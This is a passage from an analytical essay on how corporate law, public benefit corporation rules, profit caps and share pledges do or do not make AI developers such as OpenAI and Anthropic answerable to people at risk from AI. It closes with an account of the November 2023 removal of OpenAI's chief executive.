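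Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined how directors and executives used this freedom. They studied all the sales of listed companies to private equity firms for at least $50 million that they could identify between 2000 and 2019 in states with such a law. They excluded states that let companies opt in or out, which left 110 sales. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and have strong reasons to cut costs. An earlier study had found that employment at listed companies fell by 13%, relative to similar companies, in the two years after such a purchase. Directors who cared about employees therefore had good reason to bargain for them, and time to do so, since the median sale took almost six months from first contact to signature.

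| Group | What the sellers obtained in the 110 sales |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | Typically a price well above the market price before the deal |
| Executives | A firm commitment to keep the chief executive or other top executives in 33% of sales |
| Employees | Temporary protection of pay and benefits for retained staff in 68% of sales, usually for about a year; terms about keeping jobs in five sales |
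| Customers | One promise, about privacy |
| Suppliers and creditors | Nothing |
| Local communities | A vague pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of sales, and to continue local investment or giving in 4% |
| The environment | Nothing |

Employees could not enforce the terms about keeping jobs in any of the five sales. The sale of Heinz included pledges about its Pittsburgh headquarters, but two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts in the United States and Canada, 350 of them in Pittsburgh.

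Bebchuk and colleagues attribute this pattern to incentives. Shareholders elect the directors, and directors and executives usually own shares themselves. In the median sale, the outside directors together received about $8 million as shareholders, but no comparable reward depended on what happened to employees afterwards.

Sales of this kind are an unusual test. Many of the directors were about to leave, whereas a developer's directors must live with the consequences of a release. Directors who cared most about employees may also have refused to sell, and the study would not include those companies. Even so, employees are much easier to bargain for than the people at risk from AI, because directors know who the employees are and unions can speak for them. If directors seldom protected employees when the law allowed it, a law that allowed them to consider humanity without requiring it would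 probably achieve little. The main reason for hope is that an AI catastrophe could also kill the directors, which gives them a personal reason to prevent it that they lacked with redundancies.

The economist Colin Mayer replied that the directors were following the shareholder-first norms of their time, and that norms can change. In 2019 more than 180 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business association, promising to deliver value to all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 named the chief executive rather than the board, which suggests that few expected the promise to change much. Later evidence also gives Mayer little support. *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* covers all 122 acquisitions of listed companies worth at least $1 billion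 announced between April 2020 and March 2022. Directors again obtained large gains for shareholders and very little for employees.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, partly blames laws that say directors "may" consider stakeholders when they should say "shall". Bebchuk and Tallarita answer that courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions, so directors would still decide the outcome even if they had a duty to consider stakeholders. They add that the sales study found no difference between permissive and compulsory rules. That evidence is thin, because Connecticut, their example of a state that once made the duty compulsory, supplied only two of the 110 sales.

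Bebchuk and Tallarita want governments to protect stakeholders through regulation and taxes. They fear that companies' promises will weaken public demand for such laws. That doesn't seem to have happened with AI so far. Several developers claim to work for humanity's benefit, yet most Americans still want independent safety standards.

### What happens when stakeholders have votes

German workers do not have to rely on directors' goodwill, because a system called codetermination lets them elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the company's executives. They elect a third of the board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half at larger ones, where shareholders keep the tie-breaking vote.

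Comparing companies with and without worker directors is difficult because they differ in other ways, such as size. To address this, *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares German stock corporations founded shortly before and after 10 August 1994, the cutoff date in a legal reform. Those founded before it had to keep giving workers a third of board seats, while those founded later did not unless they grew past 500 employees. As a check, the paper makes the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

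Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report that the results rule out an increase of more than about 4%. They also found no sign of the lower investment some economists had predicted. If anything, companies with worker directors had slightly more capital. Studies of Finland and France reached broadly similar conclusions. These findings weaken Hansmann and Kraakman's warning about divided boards but don't refute it, because their example was boards where workers hold half the seats, and the German study tested boards where workers hold a third.

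Jäger and Schoefer think worker representation on boards has small effects partly because shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers' representatives. Many European workers also have an informal say, and unions and labour law protect them. People at risk from AI have fewer such protections, so a board seat might help them more, especially if it gave them information about dangers the company would otherwise keep secret. But a minority of directors could not stop a release unless the company's rules gave them a veto.

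Giving votes to workers does not necessarily help outsiders either. Employees held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board when regulators exposed the company's cheating on diesel emissions tests in 2015. Nothing suggests that the workers' representatives as a group knew of the fraud, but their job was to represent employees, not the people who breathed the fumes. Staff at a frontier AI developer may know more than anyone about the dangers of its technology, but many own shares that would rise in value after a successful release.

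### Acting for people and answering to them

Suppose the committee of the block of flats has the roof inspected every year because its chair worries about falling tiles. The chair is acting for the pedestrians below. The committee would also be answerable to them if they could demand the surveyor's report and get a court order for repairs. The pedestrians may be equally safe with or without those rights while this chair is in office. But if the owners then elect someone who would rather save the money, pedestrians without those rights might not learn that the inspections had stopped until a tile fell.

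People are answerable only if others can find out what they are doing and then overrule them, replace them or take them to court. Directors who are allowed to consider stakeholders may act for the people at risk, but they still answer to whoever elects them. Writing humanity's interests into a company's charter would not change that unless someone could enforce the provision.

Some arguments favor leaving protectors free of outside control. Blair and Stout thought neither shareholders nor other stakeholders should directly control directors, because the rest could not trust a board that one group controlled. A protector who answered to the public might approve a dangerous model that voters were impatient to use. Independence from investors is therefore valuable even without a public vote, but it leaves fewer people able to correct a protector who is careless, mistaken or too close to the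 company's executives.

Children and people not yet born cannot hold anyone to account, so someone else must act for them. A third party can still hold that representative to account. For example, courts supervise the guardians of orphaned children, and in the United States a state attorney general can sue a charity's directors on behalf of the public, which usually has no standing to sue.

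## What can an outsider demand of a public benefit corporation?

Leo Strine objected that constituency statutes allow directors to consider outsiders but don't require it. In 2013 Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, created a type of for-profit company that does require it, the public benefit corporation (PBC). Its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware PBCs, so their directors have a legal duty to take the farmer in Bangladesh into account, but the farmer has no way to enforce it.

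### What directors must weigh

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost anything that helps people other than shareholders, from art to medicine, including reducing a harm. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is that the company will develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

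This purpose rules out very little. A board could defend holding a model back for a year as responsible, or defend releasing it by pointing to patients who would get new medicines sooner. Experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought the company had wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

Section 365 requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the public benefit stated in the charter, and "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". That last group includes everyone an AI catastrophe could harm, even if a developer's charter names a much narrower purpose. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get.

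The same section gives outsiders no claim to enforce the duty to balance, which directors owe only to the company and its shareholders. The PBC rules give a director no "duty to any person" merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company. Similarly, the committee of a block of flats might have to consider pedestrians when setting the repair budget, but only the flat owners could complain if it forgot them. A pedestrian hit by a falling tile could still sue for the injury, and outsiders likewise keep any claims they have under other law.

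Section 365 also protects directors from their shareholders. Directors satisfy their duties if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Estimates of the risk from AI vary so widely that some person of sound judgment would probably approve almost any release.

Owning shares in a PBC does not by itself stop a director from being "disinterested", unless it would be a conflict of interest at an ordinary company. If the founder in the earlier example were a director, a court would probably still treat them as disinterested despite their expected gain of nearly $4 billion, because every other shareholder would gain in proportion to their shares.

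### The first court ruling

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on PBC directors' fiduciary duties, their duties of care and loyalty, in July 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025, the company held less cash than its loan agreements required. Two investment funds, which had lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million in new financing. In return, they could convert their loans into shares at a low price and end up with nearly 85% of the company.

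Shareholders with more than half of the stock objected to the deal and asked for a vote. Instead, a committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers and approved it. Investors with nearly 30% of the stock sued.

Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the investors' claims in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* (2026). The investors had conceded that the committee was disinterested, and their complaint criticised only its search for a better deal. Cook reasoned that PBC directors must inform themselves about all three interests, so a plaintiff who calls them uninformed must address all three. The investors later argued that the committee had not balanced the interests at all, but they had no evidence for this and had not used their right as shareholders to request the company's records.

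Cook compared the "sound judgment" test to the rule against corporate waste, under which a company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". A developer that releases a profitable model gets a great deal in return, so a reckless release might pass the test. A judge could interpret "sound judgment" more strictly when the loss is human lives rather than company assets, but no court has had to decide whether to do so.

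The case is a weaker guide to how courts would treat a claim on behalf of the public, because the plaintiffs were investors protecting their own money and did not claim that the directors had neglected students. A better-prepared plaintiff would first ask for the board's records and look for signs that it had ignored the public. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. A board that follows this advice will be very hard to sue, but directors who have to write down how they weighed a risk of mass death may also think about it more carefully.

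### A report for shareholders

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so a developer might report how many hospitals use its models and reveal little about the chance of a catastrophe. The law doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outside body certify its work, though the company's charter can.

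People who own no shares have no right to see the statement. This matters less once a company is listed, because anyone who buys one share is entitled to see it, and a document sent to thousands of shareholders is unlikely to stay secret. At a private company, outsiders depend on the board choosing to publish it.

Delaware companies can keep their statements private, so it is hard to tell how many produce them. Some other states require similar companies to publish their reports. The legal scholar J. Haskell Murray examined early examples of these companies in 2015 and found that fewer than a tenth had complied. Most were small, young businesses. A listed developer with a large legal department would be much more likely to meet the deadline, but its report might not be candid.

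### The price of standing

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and under section 367 they need at least 2% of the company's shares between them. At a private company worth $500 billion, that would be a $10 billion stake. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

Anthropic's IPO made it far cheaper to acquire standing. *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a guide for private investors, reports that the company and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026. At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, while 2% of just the shares sold in the offering would have cost more than $1.6 billion.

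A pension fund or a well-funded charity could realistically buy the $2 million in shares, but for the farmer that sum is roughly 700 years of average Bangladeshi income. Shareholders can also combine their holdings, so 24,100 people with one share each would qualify. The plaintiffs could sell their shares after the case, though perhaps at a loss.

An outsider who bought stock after learning of a dangerous release would usually be too late to challenge it. A suit over the balancing duty would probably be a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf because its directors have failed to. Delaware generally requires the plaintiffs in such a suit to have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision. A charity that wanted to be able to sue would therefore have to buy shares in advance and keep them.

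The threshold also depends on the share price on the day the suit begins. If an accident cut Anthropic's price to $20, plaintiffs would need 100,000 shares. Shareholders who had only just met the threshold before the accident would lose their standing to sue when they had the most reason to do so.

The table applies the five governance rights to a listed PBC in which one shareholder or group holds most of the votes.

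| Right | Person with no shares | Owner of one voting share | Owners of $2 million of voting shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directors | None | One vote, which the controlling shareholder can outvote | More votes, with the same limit |
| Block decisions | None | None in practice | None in practice |
| Get information | Whatever the company publishes | The statement every two years, and some records on request | The same |
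| Sue | For their own injury | Also for some breaches of directors' ordinary duties | Also to enforce the balancing duty |
| Receive money | Damages for an injury, if the company can pay | Also any dividends | Also any dividends |

### What a winning plaintiff would get

Any damages from a successful derivative suit would go to the company, not to the people at risk. The directors might not have to pay damages at all. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have such a clause. Under section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith if there was no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. At a company with the usual clause, directors who never considered the public could therefore lose the case without having to pay damages.

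A court order would be more useful because it could come before the harm. A judge might halt a release until the board had properly considered the danger. But judges are reluctant to make business decisions for directors, so the board could probably reconsider and reach the same conclusion.

Any order would also have to come quickly. MPower's shareholders sued in August 2025, more than four months after the board approved the deal. The court refused to speed up the case and ruled almost a year later, after the plaintiffs had dropped their request for an injunction. Anyone trying to stop the release of an AI model would have to learn of the plan while it was still secret and persuade a judge to act within days.

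### What the form allows

Defenders of the PBC can fairly reply that its main purpose is to protect directors who want to do good. At an ordinary Delaware company, directors may help other people only as a means of benefiting shareholders in the long run. In 2010, for example, the Court of Chancery struck down a measure that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that their stated aim of preserving the site's culture of community service did not justify the measure.

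The rule is strictest when a company is sold. Since a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, directors selling control of an ordinary company have had to seek the best price reasonably available. Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to put price first. Anthropic's board could therefore turn down a generous bid from a buyer it considered reckless.

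Being a PBC makes less difference when the company is not being sold. The directors of an ordinary developer could delay a risky model on the grounds that an accident would ruin the company's reputation, and a court would rarely question them. The PBC form makes more difference when directors expect a decision to cost shareholders money and are willing to say so.

In the earlier example, extra safety testing left shareholders about $41 billion worse off on average but saved outsiders at least $500 billion. A PBC's directors could lawfully pay for that testing, and they would want to if they valued preventing a dollar of harm to outsiders at more than about eight cents of shareholders' money.

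The form is weak because nothing obliges directors to value outsiders even that highly. A board that settled on five cents would skip the testing, and it too could say it had balanced the interests. In 2025 OpenAI accepted a stricter clause that bars its directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security, but Delaware's statute has no such rule.

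In practice, the duty to balance works mostly as a permission. This supports Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument that replacing "may" with "shall" changes little when courts defer to directors. The permission is still useful because a cautious board might need it. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Ortutay interviewed, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The statute gives developers little reason to keep their safeguards, and Kreps wonders whether competition will lead to looser ones.

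### Giving up the form, and controlling it

Companies can also stop being PBCs. Until 2020, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) generally required the support of two-thirds of the shares to adopt or drop the form. Shareholders who disagreed could often ask a court to value their shares and make the company buy them out. The 2020 amendments removed these special rules, so a company now normally needs only the board's approval and a majority of the votes, as for other changes to its charter.

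The change made it easier for a company to become a public benefit corporation and to stop being one. Veeva Systems, a software company listed since 2013, converted in 2021. xAI has already given up its public benefit status, though under Nevada's law rather than Delaware's.

The same amendments gave directors more protection. A failure to balance now does not count as bad faith unless the charter says it does. Before 2020, a company had to write this protection into its charter. The ownership threshold, which had referred only to derivative suits, now covers every suit to enforce the balancing duty.

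A controlling shareholder weakens the form further. The balancing duty binds directors but doesn't restrict how shareholders vote. Someone with most of the votes can usually replace directors who give the public more weight than that shareholder wants, and can supply the majority needed to drop the form without other shareholders' support. At Anthropic, the co-founders' 50.1% of the votes would be enough for an ordinary majority, but to drop the form they would also need approval from a board on which a trust elects most of the directors. Their votes make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from the usual requirement that most directors be independent.

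A controlling founder who cares about safety can also protect a company's mission by resisting investors who want faster releases, and may be more dependable than thousands of shareholders who could sell tomorrow. But that protection could end if the founder's views change, or if the founder sells or dies.

When one company owns all of a PBC's shares, that parent is the only shareholder with standing to enforce the balancing duty. A contract can sometimes give others a way to enforce the company's mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement gave the subsidiary's independent board primary responsibility for its social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales in the occupied West Bank. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local distributor that would continue those sales, and Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever for breaking the agreement.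 The court refused to block the sale while the case continued, and the two sides settled in December 2022.

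## Do promises to share the profits compensate the people at risk?

Of the five governance rights, AI developers have come closest to offering the public the right to receive money. OpenAI promised in 2019 to give a nonprofit all its profits above a ceiling, and later replaced that promise with a large block of shares. Anthropic pledged shares of its own in October 2026. The money could do a great deal of good, but no outsider can demand any of it, and the shares would probably be worthless after a disaster large enough to destroy the company.

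### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a ceiling, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond it. For the first investors, the ceiling was 100 times what they put in.

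Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch explained at the time. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit.

Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the earliest investors and employees first in line for profits, followed by Microsoft, which made its first investment of $1 billion later in 2019. The nonprofit would receive the surplus only after the others had reached their ceilings. This made it the residual claimant in the most profitable outcomes, which, by the standard argument for shareholder control, was a good reason for it to control the company.

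A cap on returns can also make investors more careful. Once a company can pay an investor the full capped amount, a risky release offers that investor no further gain and could cost them the whole sum. But an investor far below the cap has the same incentives as an ordinary shareholder, and most investments are far from a 100-fold return. TechCrunch reported complaints that the cap existed in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the original investment might have been enough to attract investors.

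OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with each later investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently referring to new investors. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, had asked how anyone could know that the 100-fold cap would not later become 1,000-fold. In 2023 the press reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI did not acknowledge. After 13 such rises, a 100-fold cap would exceed 1,000-fold.

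### How large OpenAI had to become

OpenAI did not publish the full list of ceilings on investors' returns, so any estimate of when the nonprofit would have received money depends on assumptions. Suppose early investors put in $200 million with a ceiling of 100 times their investment, and later investors put in $40 billion with a ceiling of seven times. The company would have to pay the first group $20 billion and the second $280 billion, a total of $300 billion, before the nonprofit received anything. Every dollar after that would go to the nonprofit.

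If the ceilings rose by 20% a year, the threshold would reach about $746 billion after five years. A company that grew more slowly than its ceilings might never reach them.

The nonprofit's claim still had some value below the threshold because the company might grow past it, just as a stock option has value today if the share price might rise far enough. But the claim was a poor source of money for the near future, and OpenAI had not yet made a profit when it gave up the arrangement.

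### What replaced the cap

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the ceilings on investors' profits and gave its investors ordinary shares, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the plan. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued this stake at about $130 billion and wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

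The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the company meets a condition. Taylor mentioned only "a valuation milestone", but OpenAI's description of its structure says that the share price must have risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of nearly 17% a year.

The table compares the old and new claims. It assumes that the company's value equals the total it will ever pay its owners and that the Foundation's stake stays at 26%. It leaves out the warrant and employees' capped returns. The first two columns of claims use the invented investments above.

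| Value of the company | Old claim, with ceilings of $300 billion | Old claim, after five yearly rises of 20% | New claim: 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $254 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | about $4.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new stake is worth more than the old claim only while the company is worth less than about $405 billion if the ceilings are fixed, or about $1 trillion if they rise. Above those values, the old claim's advantage grows quickly, because the nonprofit would have received all of each additional dollar and now receives 26 cents. At $5 trillion with fixed ceilings, the nonprofit would have to own 94% of the company to match the old claim, so the warrant would need to be enormous to make up the difference.

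The comparison is somewhat unfair to the new arrangement. Investors might have supplied less money under the old terms, which would have made OpenAI less likely to reach $5 trillion. A stake that the Foundation can sell soon is also more useful for preventing a catastrophe than profits that may arrive in 2040. But OpenAI had justified the cap by predicting that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff, and the restructuring gave up most of the public's claim to that value.

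### What the Foundation has spent

The Foundation promised to begin with $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and protect society from them. Taylor gave no timetable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. At the end of that year, the Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, which presumably reflect the warrant. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, a tiny fraction of its wealth, but it had owned the shares for only two months and had started the year with $14 million.

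Spending rose in 2026. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from early December, says the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The approved sum is 4% of the $25 billion pledge and 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is not a private foundation, but 5% of its assets would be more than $8 billion.

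In October 2026 the Foundation announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism. All are based in the United States, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). These grants may be worth making, but they don't compensate the farmer in Bangladesh. The resilience programme could do more for the farmer without sending any money, because a better defence against engineered pandemics would protect people everywhere.

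Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, likened the Foundation to a corporate charity that would serve the company's interests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. There is some support for that worry, because the value of nearly everything the Foundation owns depends on OpenAI's success, even though its directors are supposed to put its mission first. In the earlier worked example, the owner of 26% of the company would expect to gain about $73 billion from the risky release.

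### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed its prospectus. In *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, Rao (2026) discussed the pledge alongside the coming stock market listing and growing public hostility to AI. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline.

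If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would begin with $50 billion of shares, or about $6 for each person alive. If the company's value then doubled, the board could add 2% at $1.5 trillion and another 2% at $2 trillion, bringing the fund to 9%, or $180 billion. If each step instead required a 50% increase over the previous one, the board could not add the second 2% until the company reached $2.25 trillion. The board could also decline to add anything, so only the first 5% is firm.

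Anthropic lists large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses of the shares, and mentions workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the company's estimate that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, but this includes pledges by the founders and employees. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and they could choose causes unrelated to the people at risk.

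The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI's business, whereas Anthropic's fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. Anthropic says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity to keep its options open. The announcement did not identify who would oversee the fund or receive its money (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). A parent company normally controls a subsidiary it wholly owns, so Anthropic's board has the final say over gifts unless the fund's rules give it to someone else. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of that board's seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

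The fund is also unlikely to give the public a vote, because Delaware law generally prevents a company from voting its own shares, including those it holds through a subsidiary.

### The Windfall Clause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI companies could promise to share any astronomically large profits with all of humanity. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues developed this into a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a few months after OpenAI announced its cap. Before a company had any serious prospect of such profits, it would sign a binding commitment to donate a portion of them.

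The proposed scale works like income tax, with brackets set as shares of the world's annual output. A developer would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of that output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of it, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. The world now produces about $110 trillion a year, so a developer would owe nothing on its first $110 billion of annual profit and only about $10 billion on a profit of $1.1 trillion.

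O'Keefe and colleagues considered a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, a year in which they assumed world output would be $268 trillion. The company would owe $488 billion under its promise, a little under a tenth of its profit. For a company with a 1% chance of such success, they put the expected cost in today's money at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The expected cost is low because success is unlikely, so signing would be much more expensive for companies that already expect to dominate the industry.

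Governments could tax the profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. Their main reply is that most taxes stay in the country that collects them, whereas a company could send windfall money abroad, which is a real advantage for the farmer in Bangladesh. They also worried that companies would find loopholes or move profits around to avoid paying what they had promised. OpenAI's history suggests that a company may also renegotiate its promise before any money is due.

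### Can a share of the gains pay for the risk?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it would be wrong for a few people to keep the whole windfall, partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk" of the innovations behind it. That seems right. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that profits should be shared because human labour and creativity produced the data from which the models learn. A developer might go further and argue that sharing the gains makes it acceptable to impose the risk, but this is much harder to defend.

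In the earlier example without wider benefits, a 26% stake would give outsiders an expected gain of $73 billion, against an expected loss of $1 trillion. Even if outsiders owned the entire company, they would expect to gain only $282 billion. Unlike insurance, their shares would also be worthless after a catastrophe, when the survivors would need the money.

A company could instead pay people in advance, but the sums would be vast. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion comes to about $21 for each person alive. At $10 million for each death prevented, as before, $21 would compensate someone for about a two-in-a-million added risk of death. Poorer people can afford to pay much less for safety, but even at $100,000 for each death prevented, $21 would cover an added risk of only about two in 10,000. Both risks are far below the 1% in the example and Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25%.

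Payment also usually justifies a risk because the person can refuse the deal. A miner who thinks the extra wages are too low can look for other work, but nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe by returning the $21. Robert Nozick discussed a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If people may cross others' boundaries whenever they pay compensation afterwards, the person crossing them sets the terms and keeps most of the benefit of the exchange. The two sides might have divided that benefit quite differently if they had negotiated beforehand.

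No fund can compensate the dead. After a smaller disaster, a fund could pay survivors and bereaved families, but only if it had sold many of its shares beforehand and put the money into something that kept its value. It could also spend the money on prevention before any disaster. Both are good reasons for the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund to sell shares early, even if they give up some later growth.

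Defenders of rapid development can reply that profit shares were never the main reason to accept the risk. People tolerate cars, electricity and air travel because these technologies make life better for almost everyone, and nobody asks each pedestrian to consent to each car. If innovators usually capture about 2% of the value they create, as William Nordhaus estimated, then the benefits of using AI would be far larger than any gift from a foundation. A new malaria drug could save a farmer's children in Bangladesh even if no developer gave the country any money. Delay also causes deaths, and someone with a fatal illness may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would not.

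This is the strongest case for going ahead, and it could succeed if the benefits are large enough and the risk small enough. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this standard in many countries. Most people who face its dangers also benefit from it, and they can vote for governments that set speed limits and require brakes. The farmer may benefit from AI just as much, but has no comparable influence over how carefully developers proceed. The shareholders in the earlier example would not pay for testing that halved the risk, even though the testing would preserve nearly all the benefits.

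## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in November 2023?

In November 2023 OpenAI was still a nonprofit that controlled a capped-profit company, and its directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had the job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. At no other frontier developer have directors with a duty to the public removed the chief executive, so the episode is the best evidence of whether directors can act on that duty when investors and staff object.

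### What the board had the power to do

A nonprofit company has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to build safe artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity. The directors chose their own successors, and no investor could appoint or remove a director. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of OpenAI's for-profit company, but it had no seat on the board.

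Investors knew when they put in their money that OpenAI's mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, quote the notice in which OpenAI told this to everyone who invested in the for-profit company. OpenAI also warned them that they could lose the whole investment and advised them to view it "in the spirit of a donation".

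Dismissing a chief executive is an ordinary use of a nonprofit board's power. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of such a board's most important tasks, and that the board may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but few lawyers would disagree with him on this point. The trial ended with the judge dismissing Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

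*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, explains that usually only fellow directors and a state attorney general can sue a nonprofit's directors for neglecting its purpose. The farmer in Bangladesh was one of the people OpenAI's board was meant to serve, but could not choose its members or sue them.

### The five days

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document on Thursday 16 November dismissing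 Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

They told Altman by video call at noon on Friday. Their public statement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman lost his position as board chair and resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. It publicly stood by its partnership with OpenAI but privately pressed the board to bring Altman back. Thrive Capital, an investment firm that was preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's employees, also pressed for his return.

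Over the weekend, the company's executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her reply shocked the staff, but it was a fair reading of the board's legal duty, which was to humanity and not to the company's survival. Sutskever, who was in the room, testified in October 2025 that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that these were not among them (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

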